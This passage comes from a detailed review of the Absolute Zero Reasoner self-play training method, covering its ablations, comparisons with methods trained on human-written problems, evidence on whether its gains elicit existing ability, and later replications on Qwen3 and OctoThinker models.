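| Proposer prompted but not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 | +5.6 |
| Proposer not shown past puzzles | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 | +4.0 |
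| No induction puzzles | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 | +4.0 |
| Deduction puzzles only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 | |

Without proposer training, the model kept 5.6 points of the 7.0-point gain. It still wrote all its own puzzles, and the proposer still changed as the solver learned because the two share parameters. But it received no reward for setting puzzles of a suitable difficulty and no penalty for invalid ones. Those incentives account for at most a fifth of the gain. They also take a lot of compute, since the eight extra attempts at each proposed puzzle make up as much as four fifths of the answers generated in each round. Zhao and colleagues accept that proposer training "may not be the most critical factor for now". They suspect that learning to propose and learning to solve may interfere with each other.

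Showing the proposer its past puzzles mattered more. When the researchers replaced the six examples with a fixed prompt for deduction and abduction, the average fell by 3.0 points, even though the proposer was still learning from its rewards. Zhao and colleagues suggest past puzzles make new ones more varied. If so, variety contributes more than careful control of difficulty.

Nearly all the losses are in maths, where the average falls by 2.4 to 6.4 points. The code average stays within one point of the full method's in every version. Oddly, removing induction, the only task that requires the solver to write a program, lowered the coding average by 1.0 point and the maths average by 5.1. If the program-writing task accounts for almost half of the maths gain, working through programs in words can't be the only reason AZR's practice helps with maths.

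The versions with fewer task types may also have had less practice. AZR normally solves 64 puzzles of each type per round, so a model trained only on deduction would solve a third as many unless the researchers added deduction puzzles to make up the difference. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they did, and they didn't test induction alone.

Each version comes from a single training run, and the paper gives only averages for the reduced versions. AZR-Base-7B got 11 more questions right than its starting model on the two AIME tests and AMC 2023 combined. Losing just those 11 answers would lower its maths average by 5.3 points, as much as hiding the past puzzles did. Without proposer training, the maths average was 2.4 points lower, which equals four or five AIME questions and could easily be chance. The larger losses are more convincing because three different changes each produced one,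 but the caption's claim that "all components are essential" is too strong.

### Starting from human-written programs

The model still wrote its own puzzles in all four reduced versions. The paper's most direct comparison of human-written and self-made material is the trial that started from LeetCode programs, because it changed only the starting set of programs. With the human-written programs, coding scores were higher only early in training, and maths scores ended lower.

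The trial is still a weak test, because the human-written programs soon became a minority. The usual initial stock has 256 triplets, and each round can add 64 new ones for deduction and 64 for abduction. If the LeetCode stock was the same size and every proposal passed the checks, there would have been as many of the model's own puzzles as LeetCode programs after four rounds. The proposer's examples come from the whole stock, so fewer of them would have been LeetCode programs as training went on.

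This dilution could explain why the early advantage in coding disappeared, but it explains the lower maths scores less easily. If those scores aren't due to chance, self-made material may suit maths better, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or the early examples may have influenced later puzzles even after they had become rare. Either way, the trial tested human-written programs as a starting point for the model's own puzzles, not as a replacement for them throughout training.

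### Changes that didn't help

Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve the puzzles with an error-prediction task, but it took more computing power without improving the test scores. In another trial, they asked the proposer about half the time to build on one to three earlier programs. They hoped this would make the puzzles progressively harder, but the model often returned an earlier program's result unchanged.

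The complexity rewards used standard measures from software engineering. For variety, the researchers rewarded programs whose text differed from the examples in the prompt, and separately rewarded inputs and outputs that had rarely appeared before. Neither variety reward made a significant difference, perhaps because showing the proposer past puzzles already provided most of the useful variety.

The proposer's programs often contained comments explaining what the code did, and some contained variables that gave away part of the answer. Zhao and colleagues tried removing each to make the puzzles harder for the solver. Removing the comments caused a significant drop in performance, and removing the variables also lowered performance on the puzzle tasks. They think the comments act as hints from the proposer, which make some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. They left both in, except in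 the initial stock.

Harder problems can hurt performance in ordinary training too. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of maths problems, one of mixed difficulty and one mostly hard. The hard set gave a better MATH500 score, 78.6 against 75.8, but a much worse score on the original HumanEval coding test, 73.1 against 82.3. AZR relies on practice in one subject to improve another, so pushing its puzzles towards maximum difficulty might be a mistake.

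### The missing comparison

To measure the value of self-made puzzles, researchers would need to compare AZR with a model trained on the same three task types, using puzzles built from human-written programs. The two would need the same starting model, training algorithm and number of puzzles. Zhao and colleagues didn't include such a model. Building its puzzles would take little human labour, because a computer can run existing programs to get the outputs, and a language model could supply the inputs and the messages for induction.

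Either result is plausible. A model that writes its own puzzles can adapt them as it improves, whereas a fixed collection may become too easy. But human-written programs may contain ideas that the model wouldn't think of. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical argument for the second view in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. The proposer and solver both draw on what the model learned in pretraining, so proposing puzzles adds no new information in the strict sense. The model can still learn from them, because writing a program is often easier than working out what it does, and practice can turn the result of that work into a reusable skill. But Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed source of information limits how much a model can improve this way, and that a self-improving system should seek material from outside.

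Their evidence that AZR's proposer tends to write trivial problems that return their input unchanged is weaker than it looks. The AZR paper describes a similar failure in the abandoned trial with combined programs, not as a finding about the final method.

### Training on human-written programs

The large project most similar to AZR came out three months earlier. *CODEI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected about 455,000 usable code files, mostly in Python, and turned them into 3.5 million exercises. Half asked for a program's output and half for a possible input, like AZR's deduction and abduction puzzles, but there was no induction task. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, tidied the programs and wrote out the reasoning for each exercise. Smaller models then learned to imitate that reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

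One of the models they trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which is also the starting model for AZR-Coder-7B. They also trained every version on about 1.18 million general instruction examples. The table shows scores with and without the program exercises, including the average over 14 reasoning tests.

| Test | Instruction examples only | With CodeI/O exercises first |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests | 54.8 | 57.2 |
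| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 71.6 | 71.9 |
| CruxEval-I (predicting inputs) | 61.3 | 63.6 |
| CruxEval-O (predicting outputs) | 60.0 | 64.9 |

A second version of the exercises, in which DeepSeek-V2.5 had a chance to correct its wrong answers, raised the average to 57.7. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.2 with the first version and to 52.1 with the second.

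The CodeI/O model gained 0.3 points on MATH, and AZR-Coder-7B gained 18.6 points on MATH500, which uses problems from the same collection. These gains can't show which kind of exercise is better because they start from very different levels. Instruction examples, which included maths, had already brought the CodeI/O model to 71.6, whereas AZR-Coder-7B rose from 54.0 to 72.6.

CodeI/O does show that the form of the exercise matters. When Li and colleagues asked the model to write the programs from their descriptions instead of predicting inputs and outputs, the average was 54.9, almost the same as without any program exercises. That version had far fewer distinct examples, which may partly explain why it did worse than predicting inputs and outputs. Training on 7.7 million files of ordinary educational Python code gave an average of 54.8. Human-written programs helped most when the model had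 to reason about what they did, which AZR's deduction and abduction puzzles also require.

The improvement might have come from DeepSeek-V2.5's reasoning rather than the programs. To check this, Li and colleagues had the same model rewrite the answers in a general collection of questions from the web. Training on the rewritten collection worked better than using the original, but not as well as training on CodeI/O.

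CodeI/O and AZR both gained little from combining output prediction (deduction) with input prediction (abduction). Training on CodeI/O's output exercises alone gave an average of 56.4, input exercises alone gave 56.1, and a mixture of about the same size gave 56.7. Adding abduction to deduction raised AZR-Base-7B's score by only half a point. Induction, which CodeI/O lacks, made a bigger difference to AZR.

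Cheng and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison by using reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, as AZR-Base-7B did, and trained a separate model on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects, one of which consisted of CodeI/O's input and output exercises. They removed problems that a weak model nearly always solved or that a strong model never solved. This filtering does part of what AZR's proposer reward does.

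Researchers found that maths and coding scores improved readily after training in other subjects. Scores rose most on easier tests such as MATH500 and MBPP, and much less on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. These results cover training in other subjects generally, so they don't isolate the effect of the program exercises. But they suggest that some of AZR's maths gain needs no special explanation, because practice in many subjects can raise maths scores. AZR-Base-7B's 7.8-point gain on LiveCodeBench is harder to explain this way.

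*CodeReasoner* (2025) also used input and output prediction. Its 7-billion-parameter model beat a CodeI/O model of the same size by 27% or more on those tasks. However, the paper evaluates reasoning about code, so its results provide little evidence about whether such practice helps with maths.

### Using human problems to guide the proposer

The proposer can also draw on human-written material. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) kept AZR's three task types but showed the proposer hard contest problems that earlier models had failed to solve. The proposer wrote an easier version of each problem, then a harder version of the easier one. The solver practised on these variants and never on the human-written problems.

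Jana and colleagues compared this method with the released AZR-Coder-7B and with a model trained with ordinary RLVR on 601 LiveCodeBench problems. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and were tested on 216 later LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training | Solved on one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 20 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| AZR | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| GASP | 18.3 | 33.7 |
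| 601 human-written problems | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| GASP and the human-written problems | 19.9 | 34.5 |

With one attempt, GASP leads AZR by less than two problems, which is about as large as the variation between GASP's own runs. The lead is clearer with 20 attempts. Combining guided puzzles with human-written problems gave the best result on both measures, so the two seem to complement each other.

The test favours the models that used human-written problems, because those problems came from the same source as the test questions. From each of these models' training runs, Jana and colleagues also chose the saved version with the best results over 20 attempts on the test itself, whereas AZR's makers had chosen theirs for its results on a wider range of coding and maths tests. When Jana and colleagues chose by single attempts instead, the model trained only on human-written problems reached 20.4%.

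AZR therefore achieved about three fifths to three quarters of the single-attempt gain from the human-written problems, without training on any contest problems. But the 601 human-written problems were ordinary programming tasks, not AZR's three task types, so even in this comparison the training problems differ in kind as well as in who wrote them.

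## Did AZR teach new ability, or bring out what the model already had?

After training, AZR-Coder-7B correctly answers many questions that its starting model got wrong. Training may have taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or the starting model may already have been able to solve them, but only occasionally or in a form the scoring program couldn't read, and training made it give correct, readable answers more often. Researchers call the second possibility elicitation.

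If AZR taught new ability, the trained model should solve some problems that the starting model never solves, however often it tries, and its gains should depend on what it practised. If AZR mainly elicited existing ability, the starting model should catch up given many attempts, and very different kinds of training should produce similar gains. The answer affects how much a model could improve by training on puzzles it makes itself, because elicitation stops helping once a model does reliably what it could already do sometimes.

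### Giving the starting model more attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training then raises its success rate to 80% on A but lowers it to zero on B.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
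|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the untrained model solves both problems and the trained model solves only one. In practice, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one.

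In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models trained by RLVR with their starting models. Four of the researchers, including Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang, also co-wrote the AZR paper, which appeared a month later. The team tested three of AZR's rivals, SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and CodeR1-12k, but not AZR itself. They gave each trained model and its starting model the same prompts and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

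The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, CodeR1 failed to solve four that its starting model could solve, and solved one that its starting model could not.

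Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model AZR-Base-7B started from, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. They compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including GRPO and Reinforce++.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
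| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |

Training nearly tripled the share of Omni-MATH problems solved in one attempt, while the share solved in 256 attempts stayed the same or fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

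The first conclusion fits these numbers better than the second. The model trained with Reinforce++ was slightly ahead of its starting model even at 256 attempts, and AZR uses a variant of that algorithm. The clearest narrowing came from long training on the same 2,000 problems, and AZR's constant supply of new puzzles might prevent such narrowing.

### Can lucky guesses explain the result?

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct maths answer by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the untrained model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. On AIME 2024, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems and set aside a seventh as ambiguous.

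They may have been lenient. One of the responses they print as correct answers a problem about a town of 900 people who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy hearts. Qwen2.5-7B adds the four totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. These errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. Programming problems are better evidence, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. The starting models caught up on those too.

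Zhao and colleagues write that behaviours such as enumeration and trial and error "all emerged through AZR training". But in its response to the candy-heart problem, Qwen2.5-7B without AZR training first gets a negative number of residents, rejects this as impossible and starts again. AZR may have made such behaviour more common, but the model was already capable of it.

A more basic objection is that one success in 1,024 attempts is a generous standard for ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a solution, but argue that the numbers of attempts they use are practical. But someone without an answer key can do little with one correct answer among a thousand wrong ones. Raising the single-attempt score from 10% to 28% is therefore a real improvement, even if the model could already produce every solution.

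### Later evidence for and against

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the comparison on two smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on 7,500 MATH problems and confirmed that single-attempt accuracy rose but pass@k at large k did not. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests how this happens. It sorted the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the SimpleRL-Zoo model by the kind of reasoning used. The most successful kinds were more frequent in the SimpleRL-Zoo model, but on some tasks each kind succeeded about as often in both models.

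There is also evidence that training can do more than bring out existing ability. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Answers closer to the true value earned a higher reward. After training, the model's reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Wu and colleagues think it had learned to combine single steps, which it already did accurately, into longer calculations. AZR's deduction puzzles require a similar skill. But 16 attempts is a much weaker test than 256, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't pass it under the same training.

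The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues, at least for training that follows a curriculum. AZR's proposer creates its own curriculum, but none of these four studies tested AZR, so any conclusion about it is indirect.

In the only direct comparison, Jana and colleagues tested AZR-Coder-7B and its starting model on later LiveCodeBench problems, with no more than 20 attempts per problem. AZR's lead shrank from 3.9 points with one attempt to 1.5 with 20, as we would expect if training brought out ability the model already had. The remaining 1.5 points amount to about three problems, and nobody knows whether that lead would remain with 256 attempts.

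### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training mostly elicits existing ability, it might work even when the rewards are bad. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a 2025 essay, quote these gains on MATH500 from the paper's abstract:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
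| Correct answers | 28.8 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 24.6 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| The right answer format | 16.4 |

Random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. One explanation involves clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a limit of 20%, which sets bounds of 0.68 and 1.02. If the probability falls below 0.68, random rewards push it back up on average. They would push it back down only above 1.02, which it cannot reach because probabilities stop at 1. A token at 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, so the two pushes can balance. Random rewards therefore reinforce the model's existing strong preferences. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw GRPO develop the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good choices.

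*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, calls the question open and lists two other explanations: memorised test questions and the strength of the model. It also notes that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse.

A later experiment makes the pattern look less specific to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on prompts that contained a general instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out questions still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the instruction was present, but the outcome was sharply different without it. The paper reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both of which Zhao and colleagues used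 as starting models for AZR.

The two experiments indirectly weaken any argument that relies on the size of AZR's gains. AZR-Coder-7B gained 18.6 points on MATH500, less than Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from random rewards, so a gain of that size doesn't prove that a model learned from the content of its puzzles. However, neither experiment included an AZR model, and AZR's rewards are neither random nor wrong, since Python checks the answers.

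### Training on one example

A large set of training problems can be as unnecessary as good rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single maths problem, repeated to fill every batch, and evaluated them on the same six maths tests as the AZR paper.

| Starting model | Maths average before | After 1 example | After 1,209 examples |
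|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

The two Qwen rows use different examples. The one for the 7B model asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. It isn't hard, and the untrained 1.5B model usually solved all of it except the last step, a cube root. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7. A problem that a model can nearly solve, with an inexact answer, can't have taught it much mathematics. Yet training on this problem alone raised the 7B model's score by 17.8 points, compared with 20.4 points from training on 1,209 problems.

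Wang and colleagues attribute part of such gains to better formatting, whether the model trains on one example or the full set. They also found effects that formatting doesn't obviously explain. Test scores kept rising long after the 1.5B model had mastered its one problem, and some examples worked much better than others. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

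*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Wu from *Reasoning or Memorization?*) links such surprising results to how well a model already matches the task. That would fit the small gains on Llama in both Wang and colleagues' experiment and AZR's.

Wang and colleagues didn't train or test AZR, so this evidence is indirect too. But if training on one problem can produce most of the gain from training on 1,209, the size of a rival's training set is a poor guide to how much the rival learned from it. That would make it less surprising that AZR can match the rival without human-written problems.

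### Test questions recalled from pretraining

Another possibility is that training helps a model retrieve answers it saw in pretraining. Wu and colleagues looked for memorised questions by showing models the first part of a test question and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing 60% of the text.

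| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 questions) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B had evidently been trained on many MATH500 and AMC questions, or copies of them, before AZR training began. Given the first 40% of one question, it completed the rest and then gave a full solution with the right answer. There is little sign that it had been trained on Minerva or AIME 2025 questions. It completed three AIME 2025 questions when given 80% of the text, but so did Llama, so those endings were probably easy to predict.

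Wu and colleagues didn't test AZR or the Qwen coder models. If the coder models recall the same tests, AZR should gain more on MATH500 and AMC than on Minerva. But AZR-Coder-7B gained 19.1 points on Minerva, slightly more than its 18.6 on MATH500 and 17.5 on AMC. Its correct answers on Minerva rose from 47 to 99. AZR-Base-7B gained 13.2 points on Minerva. Recall may have contributed to some of the scores, but it can't explain the improvement on Minerva.

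### Starting scores that are too low

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with Alibaba's official figure or with the standardised results of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had scored the starting model too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Better prompts, a suitable temperature, a higher limit on answer length or a few worked examples in the prompt would have improved scores as much as the training did.

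The comparison has a weakness because it uses scores from different set-ups, and the trained models were not rerun. A better set-up might raise the trained models' scores too.

AZR wasn't among the seven papers, and some of its starting scores look more reliable than theirs. For the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Wang and colleagues measured 51.0, while Zhao and colleagues measured 64.2. For Qwen2.5-7B, Yue and colleagues measured 34.5, averaged over random samples, while Zhao and colleagues measured 64.8 with greedy decoding. Almost any sensible training would appear to produce a large gain over 34.5.

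Whether answer format matters also depends on the test. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scored the same answers twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with one that accepts an answer wherever the model clearly states it. On one multiple-choice question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the correct answer was B, and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor put the B in a box, so a program that reads only boxes marked only the second answer correct. Across three multiple-choice tests and four pairs of models, 82% of the apparent gain disappeared under the fairer scoring.

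On MATH500 and GSM8K, however, Lyu found almost no such effect with scoring programs that read only boxed answers. The starting and trained models both boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the fairer program could read. One of the starting models was Qwen2.5-7B, so this problem may account for little of AZR-Base-7B's maths gains if Zhao and colleagues' prompt worked as well as Lyu's. Lyu did not test AZR or the coder models, and the coder models' starting scores are more doubtful.

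### What do AZR's own scores suggest?

The 14B coder model scored zero on both AIME tests before training, which is the clearest sign of a format problem. After training, it got six of the 30 AIME 2025 questions right. Part of that gain is probably ability the model already had that didn't show up in its starting score.

AIME 2025 is still useful evidence, because the competition took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 and because training with random rewards barely raised scores on it. AZR-Coder-7B went from one correct answer to three, and AZR-Base-7B from one to four. All the changes are gains, but at 7B they amount to only two or three questions each. They are also poor evidence of new ability, because Qwen2.5-7B without further training solved 23 of the 30 problems in the previous year's AIME over repeated attempts. A few more correct answers on the first attempt are what we would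 expect if AZR brought out ability the model already had.

LiveCodeBench gives stronger evidence because it has more problems. AZR-Coder-7B solved 279 of them (31.7%), up from 175 (19.9%) for its starting model, which is too large a gain to be luck. Some of the gain could come from memorised solutions, since many of the problems are older than the starting model. But AceCoder, trained very differently from the same starting model, achieved much of the same gain, solving 255. Among the models trained from Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo matched AZR-Base-7B on this test, although its further training covered only maths. If AZR's puzzles had taught new programming skills, AZR-Base-7B should have scored higher than SimpleRL-Zoo.

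AZR-Base-7B's overall tie with Alibaba's instruct model is also easier to explain if both kinds of training drew on what Qwen2.5-7B already knew.

The gains in maths are harder to explain as the simplest kind of elicitation, in which training only corrects how the model presents its answers. The version of AZR-Base-7B that practised only deduction also learned to reason and then state a final answer. If that were all AZR taught, this version should have improved about as much as the full method, but it gained 4.5 points in maths, against 10.9. The content of the practice therefore seems to matter, although each version was trained only once. The practice may have taught the model to choose its better methods more often, or to carry them out more accurately over many steps.

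On balance, the evidence favours the view that AZR's gains come mainly from bringing out abilities the starting model already had. It includes no problem that an AZR model solves but its starting model has been shown unable to solve. Finding one would require giving each model several hundred attempts at problems newer than Qwen2.5. Anyone with enough computing power could run that test, since the main AZR models and their starting models are public.

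## Do later experiments bear the results out?

Other teams have confirmed that AZR improves the models it starts from, but not that it beats models trained on human-written problems. None of the later papers discussed here repeats the original comparison of the two main AZR models with ten others. Acceptance at NeurIPS doesn't confirm that comparison either, because peer reviewers don't normally retrain a paper's models.

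### Which teams ran AZR themselves?

Chae and colleagues came closest to repeating the original comparison at 7B. They tested the 3B and 7B coder models before and after AZR training on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME, varying the number of attempts per problem. The AZR models did better with few attempts and the starting models did better with many, although the difference with many attempts wasn't statistically significant. This fits Jana and colleagues' finding that AZR's lead on LiveCodeBench shrank as the number of attempts rose to 20, and it strengthens the case that AZR training mainly brings out abilities the starting model already has. The experiment doesn't show how AZR compares with the models it was originally benchmarked against.

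*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, reports the widest re-run, which applied AZR's public code to four starting models that Zhao and colleagues hadn't used. Two were Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, from the generation after Qwen2.5. The other two were OctoThinker models, which another team made by further pretraining Meta's Llama models.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, ran AZR's official code on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions. After 100 training steps, a fifth of AZR's usual run, the model's average over 22 tests of maths, coding, reasoning and general knowledge had risen from 55.3 to 57.7. Its HumanEval+ score stayed at 68.3, and it got 29 of 83 AMC questions right, down from 33. The team also used supervised fine-tuning to train the same starting model on 967 existing questions with answers, and its average fell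 to 53.9. AZR clearly beat the fine-tuned model, but that model is a weak baseline because it scored lower than the one it started from.

Three more papers list AZR scores that add little or no independent evidence:

- Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, state that they took theirs from the Meta paper.
- Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, give ten AZR scores for each Qwen3 model, and all of them match Meta's to the decimal.
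- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, give scores for all four of Meta's starting models in a February 2026 version of their paper, and most of these match too.

Separate training runs would hardly agree so closely, so these three papers and Meta's are best counted as one test of AZR.

### Do the gains hold on newer models?

The Meta team's overall average covers seven maths tests and four general reasoning tests but no coding tests, so it doesn't test the coding half of AZR's original claim.

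| Starting model | Untrained | After AZR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 40.7 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.5 | +3.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.7 | +7.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.4 | +8.9 |

AZR raised the average on all four models, including the two descended from Llama. But other teams measured much higher scores before training for some of the same models, which would make the gains smaller. The next table compares averages over the seven maths tests.

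| Starting model | Untrained (Liu and colleagues) | Untrained (Huang and colleagues) | Untrained (R-Quest, 2026) | After AZR (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 48.6 | not tested | 52.6 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.5 | 26.6 | 24.9 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 26.1 | 36.4 | not tested | 34.3 |

The R-Quest figures come from *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which didn't test AZR. AZR's maths gain disappears on OctoThinker-3B and shrinks from 6.0 points to 0.2 on Qwen3-4B-Base when measured against the paper's scores for the untrained models.

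AZR might also have scored higher in the other teams' tests, so these comparisons can't show that its training had no effect. But results for one model suggest that better test conditions help untrained models more than trained ones. Two teams trained Qwen3-4B-Base with R-Zero, another self-play method. The trained model's maths average was 49.9 in Huang and colleagues' tests and 49.1 in Li and colleagues', although the untrained model's scores were 3.6 points apart.

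Some of the scores Meta reports for models before AZR training are plainly too low. OctoThinker-3B got 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where random guessing would get about 25%. The model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could use. AZR training raised its score to 19.2%, which is still below random guessing.

The gain on Qwen3-8B-Base is the most reliable, because two teams got the same average maths score for the model before training. AZR raised that score by 4.0 points, compared with 10.9 for Qwen2.5-7B in the original paper. The two averages use different tests, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but a smaller gain makes sense if Qwen3's pretraining left less ability for AZR to bring out.

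Meta's table also has some odd coincidences. On OctoThinker-8B, Meta's method has exactly the same score as the best of the other methods on 7 of the 11 tests. On Qwen3-4B-Base, AZR, Meta's method without documents, and Meta's method with AZR's reward rule all have an overall average of 40.7. These matches could be chance or errors in the tables, but they are a reason not to put much weight on small differences.

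### Do human-written examples or documents help?

In Meta's method, SPICE, one model again writes questions and answers them, but it bases the questions on 20,000 documents. It takes each answer from the document, then tries to answer the question without seeing the text. People wrote most of the documents, but nobody had to write questions for them. SPICE scored higher than AZR on all four starting models, by 2.2 to 4.2 points overall.

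Meta also tried using a fixed, stronger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, to write the questions. AZR beat this version by about a point on three of the four starting models. That fits the original result against AceCoder, whose problems also came from a stronger model.

Yu and colleagues instead added human-written examples. Their method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The question writer is given up to five of these examples at a time, and the solver trains on them along with the generated questions. The table gives averages over nine maths and general reasoning tests, again with no coding tests.

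| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| AZR | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All of WebInstruct (General-Reasoner) | 54.3 | 56.0 |

General-Reasoner is the best available rival that starts from the same newer models and is trained on human-written material. It beats AZR by 7.4 points at 4B and 3.2 at 8B, and by slightly more on the maths tests alone. AZR's scores come from Meta's experiment, so differences in testing may account for part of the gap. But in the original paper, too, the best maths-trained models beat AZR in maths.

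R-Few suggests that a small amount of human-written material can help a lot. At 8B, about 11,600 examples were enough to match General-Reasoner. How a method uses the material also matters. When Chen and colleagues' question writer based half of its questions on existing ones, the average score over their 22 tests was 59.9. When it based all of them on existing questions, the average was 57.1, lower than the 58.5 from a version that used no human-written questions.

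Access to tools can matter as much as training. Xia and colleagues let Qwen3-8B-Base run Python code while answering test questions, and its maths average rose from 49.2 to 53.2 without further training. AZR scored slightly lower, at 52.6, but probably without running code. Their method, Agent0, which trains the model to use the tool, scored 58.2.

### What happens over longer training?

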